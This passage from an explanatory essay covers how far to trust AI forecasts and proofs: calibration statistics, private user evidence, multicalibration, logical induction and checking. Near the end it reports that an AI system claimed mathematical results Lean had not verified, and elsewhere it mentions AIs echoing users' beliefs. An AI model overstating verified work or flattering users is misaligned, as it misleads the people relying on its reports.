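Even then the owner has only about a one-in-two chance of noticing. If the true rate is 70 percent, the observed share will be above 70 percent about half the time, which makes the gap smaller than two standard errors. She needs about 140 forecasts for a four-in-five chance of noticing. Smaller gaps require more forecasts. The gap between 80 and 75 percent reaches two standard errors only at 256 forecasts, and the gap between 99 and 98 percent at nearly 400.

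All of these forecasts must have the same stated probability. If the 99 questions that both the bots and the professionals answered had been spread evenly over ten probabilities, each probability would have had about ten questions, and the standard error at 80 percent would have been 13 points. A tournament of this size can be used to compare overall accuracy, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often events forecast at 80 percent happen.

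The arithmetic also assumes that the outcomes are independent, but one port strike can delay dozens of shipments. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, then 64 forecasts give the owner about as much evidence as 64 / (1 + 63 × 0.1), or roughly 9, independent ones.

She can give the AI's forecasts some weight before it has a long record. Suppose she starts out trusting its 80 percent forecasts about as much as if she had seen 20 of them and 16 had come true. She then sees ten such forecasts, and five come true. Her credence in an event to which the AI gives 80 percent becomes (16 + 5) / (20 + 10), or 70 percent. The longer the record, the closer her credence should move to the observed frequency.

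### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Even a very long record of good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. A forecaster who knows only the overall rate of an event can be calibrated by always stating that rate. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated with no knowledge at all, whatever sequence of events occurs.

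Without randomising, a forecaster can't guarantee calibration. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and can predict every forecast. He makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise. Forecasts below 50 percent are then always too low, and the rest are always too high.

Suppose the opponent knows the forecaster's method but can't predict her random choices. Foster's later, simpler version of the proof shows how she can defeat him. Say she forecasts only 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent. For each of these numbers, she tracks how far the count of rainy days so far is above or below what that number implied.

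A forecast of 0 can't have been too high, and a forecast of 100 can't have been too low. So at any time, either some number has been exactly right so far, and the forecaster states it, or there are two neighbouring numbers where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Suppose it has rained on more than 60 percent of the days she said 60, and on less than 70 percent of the days she said 70. She picks one of the two at random. If it rains, saying 70 improves her record and saying 60 makes it worse. If it stays dry, the reverse is true.

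She picks the number with the smaller accumulated error proportionally more often. If her 60% forecasts have built up an error of 4 rainy days and her 70% forecasts an error of 2, she says 70% twice as often as 60%. The expected gains and losses then almost cancel, whether or not it rains. The remaining error depends on the gap between neighbouring numbers, so with a fine enough scale and enough days she can get as close to perfect calibration as she likes without ever looking at the sky.

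### Accuracy relative to a rival

The owner learns more by comparing the AI's accuracy with a rival's on the same questions. A method that uses only past outcomes can't be expected to beat a competent rival that also uses the shipments' locations. The questions need to be the same because a Brier score means little by itself. If 95 percent of shipments arrive, anyone who always states 95 percent scores 0.0475.

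An AI should be compared with whatever the owner would use without it, such as the overall rate, her own estimate or a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, applied this test to the market questions on ForecastBench, where forecasters receive the current market price. Of 527 forecasters in August 2026, 442 had scored worse than that price. After he corrected for the number of tests, none had beaten it by a statistically significant margin, although Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. The correction is necessary because, out of 500 forecasters no better than the market, about 25 would pass an ordinary 5 percent test by luck.

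A system could match the market by copying its price, so matching the market requires no knowledge beyond that price. Someone who can already see the price has little to gain from such a system. But a shop owner has no market in her shipments, so it matters more to her whether the AI does well without a price to start from.

Showing that an AI forecasts better than a rival can take more forecasts than showing that an AI is poorly calibrated. Suppose the AI states 80 percent, the rival states 70, and the AI's figure is correct. The AI's Brier score is then better by an average of (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 per forecast. But it gains 0.05 when the shipment arrives and loses 0.15 when it doesn't, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.08. The expected advantage reaches two standard errors after (2 × 0.08 / 0.01)², or 256, forecasts. This is four times the earlier figure of 64, because the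 two would tie at a true rate of 75 percent, only five points from the AI's 80.

### Which record applies?

The owner must also decide which past forecasts resemble the current one. Suppose an AI has stated a probability of 80 percent for each of 100 shipments, 12 of them from overseas, and she is now asking about another overseas shipment. The 12 are the closest match, but the standard error for them is 12 points, compared with 4 for all 100. If she expects overseas shipments to differ by only a few points, she should give most weight to the full record. If she expects a big difference, the 12 may be more useful despite their larger standard error.

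Good results on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In the Metaculus tournament, the bot team did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small. Conditional questions, such as how likely a late delivery is if the owner changes supplier, are particularly important for decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

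A new version of a model has no track record, and it may not forecast better than the old one. GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5.1, although luck could explain the difference. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it puts a system on its main leaderboard, and by then the developer may have changed the system. Forecasts also depend on the prompt, the search tools and the way a system combines several answers. Cassi's record is therefore evidence about its whole system, and much weaker evidence about forecasts from one of its models in an ordinary chat.

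To avoid waiting for new events to resolve, developers test a new version of a bot on past events, giving it only information from before each event. But the underlying model may have learned the outcome in training, in which case the test measures memory rather than forecasting ability.

### Questions that never resolve

Some of the questions people most want to ask an AI won't produce a track record in time to be useful. Astral Codex Ten asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and the system answered 7 percent. Nobody can score that forecast for years, and perhaps nobody ever will, because according to the system's explanation, the country doesn't routinely measure how many people have colds. A conditional question can't be scored at all if its condition never comes true.

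Questions that resolve quickly can also give a false picture. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 drugs a 50 percent chance of approval within five years, and it is perfectly calibrated. After one year, regulators have approved ten of them. The AI looks much too cautious because every question resolved so far is a "yes", but no question can resolve "no" until the five years are over. To avoid this, the owner should group questions by deadline and score each group only after its deadline has passed.

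Forecasters in the Metaculus Cup predict events about four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this. A user who adopts an AI's probability for an event in 2040 assumes that its skill over months extends to decades. Her credence should be more or less extreme than the AI's depending on how she expects that skill to fail.

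## What if the user knows something the AI does not?

An AI with an excellent record can still lack a fact that its user has. Suppose again that the driver phones the shop owner to say that his truck has broken down. The AI has seen only the tracking record, so it still gives the shipment a 90 percent chance of arriving. She shouldn't match that number, but she should still take it into account, because the AI may know far more than she does about how shipments get delayed.

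### Databases and analysts

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert. A *database expert* deserves deference because she has more evidence than you, and an *analyst expert* because she is better at judging what the evidence supports. Once the driver has phoned, the AI no longer has all the owner's evidence, but it may still be a good analyst.

The expert principle suits an expert whose evidence includes yours. With an analyst, you should instead adopt the probability she gives to A on the supposition that your extra evidence is true. Writing X for that evidence:

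P(A | X, and E(A | X) = x) = x

Elga calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a *guru*. In his example, he has been seeding the clouds, and his forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a probability of 5 percent. His probability of rain should be roughly what hers would be if she knew about the seeding.

He can't calculate that from the 5 percent alone. Suppose the forecaster gives a 2 percent probability that someone seeded the clouds, and a 1.2 percent probability that someone seeded them and it rains. Her probability of rain given seeding is then 0.012 / 0.02, or 60 percent. Another forecaster who thinks seeding rarely works could also start at 5 percent but rise only to 10. An AI's stated probability likewise doesn't show how the AI would respond to a fact it hasn't heard.

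Elga uses this rule to repair the reflection principle for people who expect to forget things. Joe had sushi for breakfast, but he expects that in a year he will doubt it. Under the original principle, he should doubt it now. If he treats his future self as a guru, he should instead believe what his future self would believe if he had Joe's present memories, namely that he had sushi.

Reflection principles need a separate repair for cases where someone loses track of the time. Suppose you are 50 percent confident that a train will come, and sure that if it comes, it will come in exactly an hour. Without a watch, after 55 minutes you will suspect that the hour has passed, and your confidence will have dropped to, say, 40 percent. You can predict this drop, but it gives you no reason to be less confident now. You should defer instead to the opinion you would have after 55 minutes if you knew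 that exactly 55 minutes had passed. An AI that doesn't know today's date is in a similar position. If the owner asks on Thursday evening whether a shipment will arrive by Friday, she needs the AI's probability given that it is Thursday evening.

An analyst with poor judgment may still have good data, like Elga's example of a forecaster who is well informed but drunk. Elga would defer to her only partially. He separates the question of how good her judgment is from the question of how to use her opinion once you know that. He gives no general answer to the first, because judging a dentist is so different from judging a gossipy neighbour. He also argues that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, since you can't be certain of your ability to recognise one.

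If the AI is only an adviser in this sense, its reply is one more piece of evidence, and the owner's new credence should be:

P(A | the AI states x, and X)

This is recalibration with her own evidence added. It requires no assumptions about the AI's judgment, but she has to work out for herself what the AI's reply and her evidence together indicate.

### Typing the evidence into the prompt

The easiest way to get an AI's probability given your evidence is to tell it the evidence and ask again. If the AI conditions correctly, its new probability for arrival will be its old probability for arrival given that the truck has broken down.

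This is only an approximation, because the AI learns only that someone typed "the truck has broken down". Suppose the AI knows that the shipment is on the truck, and gives arrival a probability of 0.4 if the truck has broken down and 0.9 if it hasn't. If it allows a 10 percent chance that the message is mistaken, it should state 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45. The owner heard about the breakdown directly from the driver and has no doubts, so her credence should be 0.4. An AI that tends to echo what users seem to believe may also give a user's message too much weight.

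Users can't always give the AI all their evidence. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares a medical AI that draws on millions of publications and patient records with a doctor who has cared for one patient for years. The doctor may notice that the patient seems unlike himself but be unable to say what has changed. She may also leave out a fact because she doesn't realise it matters or isn't allowed to share it. She then has to combine any evidence she hasn't shared with the AI's probability herself.

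### A diagnosis

Suppose an AI gives a patient a 20 percent chance of having a certain disease. The patient then tells his doctor that the disease runs in his family. Suppose also that 60 percent of people with the disease have a family history of it, three times the 20 percent rate among people without it.

Assume that the AI hasn't used this fact, and that its 20 percent is accurate for patients like this one. Of 1,000 patients to whom it gives 20 percent, the doctor should expect:

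| | Disease | No disease | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| No family history | 80 | 640 | 11% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Her credence should rise to 120 / 280, or about 43 percent. The calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, and three times that is 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7.

If the AI found the family history in the patient's file and has already used it, the doctor's credence should stay at 20 percent. Without the family history, the AI's odds would have been 1 to 12, or about 8 percent, so the fact has already raised the AI's probability to 20 percent. If she then moved to 43 percent, she would be counting it twice. If, having seen the reply, she thinks it equally likely that the AI did and didn't use the fact, her credence should be halfway between 20 and 43 percent, at about 31.

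The 43 percent also depends on the family history being independent of the AI's evidence given the diagnosis. That is, among people with the disease, those with a family history are no more likely than the rest to have the test results the AI relied on, and the same is true among people without the disease. If the AI has instead seen a genetic marker that often goes with a family history, then among patients to whom it gives 20 percent, a family history might be only one and a half times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it. Her credence should then rise to only 27 percent.

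A fact can matter even when it isn't evidence about the disease by itself. Suppose the AI's 20 percent depends mainly on a high blood test reading, and the doctor knows that the patient ran a marathon the day before the test, which can raise the reading. Runners are no more or less likely to have the disease, but the doctor now has another possible explanation for the reading, so her credence should be below 20 percent.

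If the doctor asks and there is no family history, her credence should fall to 11 percent, as the second row of the table shows. If she moves to 43 percent when she finds a family history but stays at 20 percent when she doesn't, her average credence will be 26 percent for a group in which 20 percent are ill. Her average credence can also be too high if she types in only the facts that worry her.

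Her extra knowledge changes what she should do only if it moves the probability across the threshold for acting. If a treatment is worth giving above 30 percent, she should give it at 43 percent, though she wouldn't at the AI's 20 percent. If it is worth giving only above 50 percent, both probabilities are too low, so she can leave the decision to the AI even though she knows more.

### Should the AI's view replace your own reasons?

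When the AI has already used the family history, its report *screens off* the doctor's evidence. In other words, the evidence adds nothing once she knows the report:

P(A | the AI states x, and X) = P(A | the AI states x)

Screening off helps to settle a debate about authority. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that if you recognise someone as an authority on a question, the fact that they believe something should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. She calls this *pre-emption*. Defenders of the *total evidence view* reply that an authority's opinion, however strong a reason, is one more to weigh with the rest. Lange (2025) applies both views to AI systems in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and sides with the total evidence view.

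The main argument for pre-emption comes from track records. If an authority is right more often than you are, mixing your own reasons with its verdict will make you wrong more often than accepting it would. We can measure this with the Brier score. Suppose the doctor would be 50 percent confident of the disease on her own, the AI gives a probability of 20 percent, and she should be 20 percent confident given the AI's report and everything else she knows. If she instead settles on a credence of r, her expected penalty goes up by (r − 0.2)². Staying at 50 percent adds 0.09, splitting the difference at 35 percent adds 0.0225, and matching the AI adds nothing.

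But the calculation assumes that her credence should be 20 percent given everything she knows, and a track record doesn't establish that. A record can show that the AI is more accurate than the doctor alone without showing that it is more accurate than a doctor who combines its probability with what she knows. A doctor who adopts the AI's 20 percent for all 1,000 patients in the table scores 0.16. If she also takes family history into account, her score improves to 0.14, even if the AI is much more accurate than she is when she works alone.

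Lange worries that an AI's general success will lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons. This amounts to assuming, without checking, that its report screens off their evidence. He proposes that users defer by default to an AI with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable
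- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider

He says that in the last situation, the user can give the AI those reasons and ask again, or weigh them against the AI's conclusion. He thinks few current systems meet the standard for deferring by default.

Deferring and withholding aren't the only options for credences. The doctor who moves from 20 to 43 percent does neither, since she starts from the AI's number and adjusts it. Lange also argues that experts who keep weighing their own reasons will keep their skills. That may be a good reason for a doctor to make her own diagnosis before looking at the AI's, but it isn't a reason to depart from the AI's number if she finds that it already reflects everything she noticed.

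In terms of probability, the total evidence view is always correct, because conditioning uses all of your evidence. Pre-emption gives the same result whenever the report screens off your own evidence. This is common when a layperson asks about something she has only read about, since the AI has probably read the same things, but less common when she asks about her own shop or patient. In court, too, the people judging usually have evidence that the expert lacks. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, criticises Zagzebski's strong conception of authority and argues that only a weaker one suits English law on expert testimony.

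Screening off can also hold for ordinary answers and fail for strange ones. Suppose an AI gives a patient a 0.1 percent chance of having a broken leg, but the doctor can see that the leg is bent halfway down the shin. The bent leg is evidence that the AI has opened the wrong patient's file, however good its track record is.

### Calibration within groups

A doctor can rarely tell from a single reply whether it screens off her evidence, but she can check over many cases. She could sort past patients by family history and see whether the AI was calibrated within each group. An AI is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated within each of many groups of cases, not only overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 in research on fairness. A system might be calibrated for a whole population but overestimate risks for some groups and underestimate them for others.

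The AI in the diagnosis example is calibrated overall, but it isn't multicalibrated with respect to family history, since 43 percent of the patients in one group have the disease and 11 percent in the other. If it were, then 20 percent of the patients to whom it gives 20 percent would have the disease, with or without a family history. This is the statistical form of remaining an expert given the user's evidence:

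P(A | the AI states x, and X) = x

This is difficult to achieve for everything a user might know. The AI needs the family history, or a proxy for it, to give the two groups different probabilities. It also needs enough data about each group. If checking one stated probability takes 64 forecasts, checking ten probabilities in each of three groups takes almost 2,000, and every further fact that divides each group in two doubles that number.

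### When a higher number should worry you less

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) propose sorting cases by how confident the user was before she saw the AI's probability, which is simpler than sorting them by each fact she might know. They also explain why a perfectly calibrated AI can fail a user who has private information.

Suppose a doctor records whether her suspicion of a disease is low or high, and then looks at the AI's probability. These are the results for 200 patients:

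| | Her suspicion is low | Her suspicion is high | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI states 20% | 12 of 80 ill (15%) | 8 of 20 ill (40%) | 20 of 100 ill |
| AI states 40% | 2 of 40 ill (5%) | 38 of 60 ill (63%) | 40 of 100 ill |

The AI is calibrated, and the doctor's suspicions are informative too. But among patients for whom her suspicion is low, those with the higher AI probability are less likely to be ill than those with the lower one. This could happen if the AI gives 40 percent mainly because of a high blood reading, and her suspicion stays low in those cases because she knows of a harmless cause for the reading.

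Suppose a further test is worth ordering whenever the probability of disease is above 10 percent. The doctor should then test everyone except the 40 patients for whom her suspicion is low and the AI states 40 percent. Few doctors would think of this policy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that if a rational person would act at some combination of her own confidence and the AI's, she would also act if either were higher. A doctor who follows this rule can't test the 80 patients in the top left of the table without also testing the 40 below them. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which every policy of this kind does worse than the best one, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated.

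"Rational" has a narrow meaning here. A doctor who had the table and conditioned on both numbers would choose correctly, and doing so would not be irrational. But users rarely have such a table, and without one it is natural to assume that a higher number means a higher risk.

The paper's remedy is to make the AI *human-aligned*, so that the true frequency never falls when the AI's confidence or the user's goes up. If alignment is exact, a user who treats higher numbers as meaning higher risk can make the best possible decisions. If it is approximate, her expected loss is at most proportional to the largest violation. Multicalibration with respect to the user's own confidence guarantees alignment. In the example, the AI would take the doctor's suspicion into account and state 15, 40, 5 or 63 percent.

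She would have to tell the AI how suspicious she is before it answers. Its reply would then screen off her level of suspicion, but not necessarily the evidence behind it. Her suspicion may be low for one patient because he ran a marathon and for another because he looks well, and the AI's 5 percent would average over both kinds of case.

### What happened when people used calibrated numbers

Experiments suggest that how much an AI's confidence helps users depends on more than its calibration. As Nalisnick and colleagues summarise them, Vodrahalli and co-authors found in 2022 that people tended to perform better when confidence values were skewed towards over- or underconfidence. Cao and co-authors found in 2024 that people benefited from seeing an AI's confidence, but that calibration made no difference.

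In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence that alignment matters too, by analysing about 15,000 judgments that 471 people had made for an earlier project. The participants dated paintings, detected sarcasm, identified cities from photos and guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, stating their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. On average, the higher the AI's confidence, the more they raised their own, whatever their initial confidence had been.

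People did better on all four tasks with the AI's help than without it. But even with that help, they outperformed the AI at only one task, identifying cities, where its confidence was best aligned with theirs. On the paintings, the AI ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people alone and 82 percent for people with the AI. The comparison covers only four tasks, which differ in many other ways, and the paper calls for caution.

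The same two researchers then ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. The player then saw an AI's probability for red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers controlled which cards the players saw. For one group, they chose the cards so that players tended to be less confident of red when the pile's share of red cards was above the AI's probability, and more confident when it was below. This made the AI badly aligned with these players.

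When their first guess was wrong, players in the better aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess than players in the badly aligned group. But the groups had also seen different cards. The researchers compared only players whose first guesses were equally good or bad, which accounts for some of this difference but perhaps not all of it.

A fourth group, which allows a cleaner test, saw the same kind of cards as the badly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's numbers separately for different levels of player confidence, using data from 302 other players. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the player's first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Alignment therefore seems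 to help, but recalibrating an AI to its users' confidence has so far produced only a small benefit.

### Combining verdicts or dividing the cases

A hospital might use a formula to combine the AI's probability with the doctor's verdict, instead of leaving that to either of them. One method that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse starts with the AI's probability and adjusts it for the human's verdict, using how often the human gives that verdict when the disease is present and when it is absent. If a doctor says "ill" for 60 percent of patients who have the disease and 20 percent of those who don't, her "ill" raises the AI's probability from 20 percent to 43 percent, just as the family history did.

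The method makes the same assumption of independence. If the doctor and the AI have looked at the same scan, her verdict partly repeats what the AI has already used, and the formula counts it twice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that if the AI has already extracted everything the scan can reveal, adding the verdict of someone who saw only the scan makes the result worse, unless the verdict carries no information at all. (Two AI systems with the same training data may repeat each other in the same way.)

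Their experiments fit this account. One combined an AI's probabilities with labels that 145 people had given to everyday images. The people and the AI could see the same images, and the best calibrated version of the AI never produced the best combination. Another experiment, on skin lesions, used simulated humans. When the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and the AI saw only the image, the best calibrated version did produce the best combination. A user's private information therefore makes combining easier, because less evidence is counted twice.

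A bare verdict still loses information. A doctor who is 55 percent sure and one who is 95 percent sure may both say "ill", and no formula can recover the difference from the verdict alone. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, a combination that uses a single verdict can't be calibrated with respect to everything the human knew. It suggests collecting several judgments from the human, or multicalibrating the AI. A doctor who can say how strongly her evidence points to the disease should report that instead of just her verdict.

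The alternative to combining is to divide the cases between the AI and the doctor. A third system usually assigns the cases, and it works well only if it can identify those where the doctor is more likely than the AI to be right. Private information makes this harder. Suppose that for a certain kind of scan the AI is right 80 percent of the time. The doctor is right 95 percent of the time with patients she has known for years, and 60 percent of the time with new ones. If the system has only the scans, and half the patients are new, it will estimate her accuracy at 77.5 percent and give every case to the AI. If the doctor instead kept the patients she knew and passed on the others, together they would be right 87.5 percent of the time.

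## What if the AI reasons better instead of knowing more?

A user can have all of an AI's evidence and still have good reason to listen to it. Suppose the shop owner wants to know whether a 40-digit number is prime. The digits settle the question, and both she and the AI have them, but the AI has done more arithmetic. They also have the same evidence when she asks it to check a proof or review a program that she could read herself.

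About one 40-digit number in 91 is prime. If her number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, as every prime of that length does, the share is about one in 37, so 2.7 percent seems a sensible credence before anyone tests it. Suppose the AI then runs a quick test that every prime passes and only one in a thousand other numbers passes by luck. Out of 36,500 numbers with the right last digit, about 1,000 are prime and pass, and so do about 36 of the remaining 35,500. Her number passes, so the AI gives a probability of 1,000 / 1,036, or about 97 percent, that it is prime. Surely she should now be nearly that confident too.

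### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory can't explain why. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the number is prime, that fact follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. So the owner must be at least as confident that the number is prime as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the number isn't prime, she must be at least that confident that it isn't. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give this argument for a digit of π in *Logical Induction* (2016), and trace the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Philosophers call it the problem of *logical omniscience*, because the theory describes someone who has already worked out every consequence of what she knows.

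The expert principle doesn't help here. If the number is prime, an ideal reasoner's credence is already 1, and it stays at 1 on the supposition that the AI states 97 percent, but the principle would require 0.97. She could defer only to an AI that she was certain would state 100 percent, and she would have no use for one. The theory doesn't cover what a real owner, who isn't ideal, should do with the AI's answer. It can make some sense of an analyst expert, because two people can weigh the same shipping data differently without breaking any law of probability, whereas those laws allow only one answer in arithmetic.

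In practice, the owner can pretend that she doesn't know which number she is looking at. She treats it as a random draw from all the 40-digit numbers with the right last digit, and the AI's test result as evidence about the draw. The ordinary proof that she should match the AI then applies. Anyone who relies on an AI's record at arithmetic does roughly this, and it works well when there are many similar questions, but less well for a famous conjecture. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and his co-authors were tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. They ask how much more confident they should have become, but there is no obvious population of similar conjectures to count.

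Others, including Ian Hacking and Paul Christiano, have proposed suspending the law about implication until someone has proved that A implies B. That allows the owner to be unsure about her number, but it doesn't determine how unsure she should be.

### A market in mathematical claims

"Logical Induction" is an attempt to answer this question. It describes a process that gives a probability to every claim in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow, separate procedure proves theorems. The probabilities work like prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if false, so a probability of 0.97 means traders can buy or sell the share for 97 cents.

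The process is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some power of the number of days. For example, suppose there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π. If the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for every digit, a trader could keep profiting by selling shares that are worth 10 cents on average. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, even though the laws of probability require each share to be priced at either $1 or nothing.

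This is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books. An inductor's probabilities may be inconsistent for a while, and a trader may make some money from that, but the inductor can't keep making a mistake that an efficient trader could keep exploiting.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a process exists by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates the traders and combines them into a single trader with a limited budget. Each day it looks for prices at which this trader can't gain. The price has to rise where the trader would buy and fall where it would sell, until no further adjustment is possible. The algorithm finds such prices only approximately, but closely enough that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, the trader can't make more than a dollar in total.

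### Trusting your own later reasoning

An inductor's opinion of its own later probabilities resembles the reflection principle. Its probability for a claim today is approximately what it expects its probability to be later, so it never goes on predicting that further thought will push its probabilities in a particular direction. The self-trust theorem adds something about particular later probabilities. In the simplified form that Garrabrant and his co-authors give, it is roughly:

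P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≳ p

The sign ≳ means "at least about", with an error that shrinks to zero over time. The inductor's current probability for a claim, conditional on its later giving that claim a probability above 95 percent, is at least about 95 percent, even if its current unconditional probability is low.

The trading picture suggests why. Suppose that, for one claim after another, the inductor's present probability was only 70 percent on the supposition that the later price would be above 95 cents. A trader could buy a share for 70 cents, with the sale cancelled if the later price isn't above 95 cents, and then sell it for more than 95. The bookmaker in van Fraassen's argument for reflection used the same strategy. That argument failed in general because a person can have good reason to doubt her later self. An inductor has much less reason to doubt its later prices, since they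 also have to withstand every efficient trader.

The simplified formula is false if read literally. One counterexample is the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the present probability conditional on that should be 0. The actual theorem avoids the problem by blurring the threshold, so that a later probability just above p counts only in part. An inductor can therefore trust its later probabilities in general and still expect to improve on them for paradoxes like this one.

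The self-trust theorem's formula has the same form as Total Trust, the condition that your estimate should be at least t given that the expert's is at least t. The similarity is only between the formulas, and the theorem appeared five years before Dorst and colleagues introduced Total Trust. The similarity extends to quantities. Another theorem in the paper with the self-trust theorem implies that if the inductor supposes it will later value something at more than 70 cents, it now values it at about 70 cents or more. This matters because trust on yes-or-no claims alone doesn't justify delegating decisions. But the proof that Total Trust does justify delegation assumes that everyone obeys the laws of probability, and an inductor fully obeys them only in the limit.

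The theorem has other limits that matter more to the shop owner. It holds in the long run, and Garrabrant and his co-authors say their bounds on how long that takes are poor. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theorem guarantees nothing about a particular claim on a particular day, so even an owner who was a logical inductor couldn't use it to settle her question about the 40-digit number. It is also about a process trusting its own later stages, and the AI is not a later stage of the owner. Nobody has shown that a language model is a logical inductor, either.

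### Trusting someone else's reasoning

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has been trying to get from the first kind of trust to the second. He began with a relation he calls *endorsement*. You endorse a source on some question if you would adopt its conclusion upon learning it. For probabilities, this is the expert principle. In his example, Alice and Bob both give a coin a 50 percent chance of having landed heads, and then Bob looks at it. Alice now endorses Bob's opinion of the coin, even if she doesn't think he is infallible. Demski studies endorsement without claiming that anyone is obliged to endorse their future self. He also extends it to choices. Alice endorses Bob's choice, relative to some goal, if she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal once she knew his.

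One published comment on the proposal says that he wants a version of Total Trust, because Total Trust is equivalent to being willing to delegate. This seems right, especially for reasoners with limited time. An AI that hasn't finished thinking knows that more thought might change its probabilities. If the owner wants to defer to the conclusion the AI would eventually reach, then the AI is a modest expert, and nobody can match a modest expert's probabilities on every question.

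Demski's question for 2026 is when a logical inductor representing the progress of human science and philosophy should trust another representing the progress of AI. *what comes with cheap math* (2026) describes his work with Anson Berns to translate the theorems about Total Trust into this setting. They then test particular proposals for a trustworthy AI against the resulting criterion, with Berns looking mainly for negative results and Demski for positive ones.

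The 2016 result, that an inductor comes to trust its own later stages, is established, but the results about two inductors are still provisional. AI systems, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, did much of the mathematics and wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At the time of writing, Demski hadn't read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. He had questioned the AI about them and found several large gaps between what it claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expected to find more. Even if the results hold up, the model differs from reality in ways that Demski lists. For example, it ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, and its account of decision-making is naive.

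He is therefore in much the same position as the shop owner with her 40-digit number. An AI has told him that certain things follow from premises he already has, and he has to decide how far to believe it. He chose to work through the proofs and write them out himself, which he expected to take weeks.

### Checking instead of deferring

The owner may have a quicker way to settle the question. If her number isn't prime, the AI can give her two smaller numbers that multiply to it. Once she has checked this proof by doing the multiplication on paper, it screens off the AI's stated probability, so the AI's confidence and track record no longer matter.

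Other answers are harder to check. Suppose she gives the AI a table of driving times and asks whether one van can visit 30 customers in eight hours. If the answer is yes, the AI can show her a route and she can add up the times. If the answer is no, it may have no short proof to show her, since nobody knows a general way to prove that no route exists with a proof that is quick to check. Similarly, in a code review, the AI can demonstrate a bug by supplying an input that makes the program fail, but it is much harder to confirm that the program has no bugs. She therefore needs to defer more when the AI reports "no route" or "no bugs" than when it reports a route or a bug.

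Whether a check is worth making depends on what it costs. Suppose the AI is 95 percent confident that a pricing formula is right, the owner thinks the AI is well calibrated on such questions, and a mistake would cost her $1,000. Using the formula unchecked then has an expected cost of $50, so a check that is sure to catch any mistake in time is worth buying for $20 but not for $80. She still uses the AI's 95 percent to make this decision, so being able to check reduces her need to defer to the AI but doesn't always remove it.

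Checks also produce a track record, much faster than forecasts do. Suppose an AI has written 400 proofs, and the owner pays a mathematician to check 30 chosen at random. If 27 are correct, the owner should be about 90 percent confident that each of the others is correct, unless something sets it apart. The choice has to be random because if the mathematician checks only the proofs that are easiest to check, the rest may well be worse.

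OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. We can't infer an error rate from the three withdrawals, because nobody had checked all the other manuscripts. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors, so readers can't assume that these are as reliable as the results with one.

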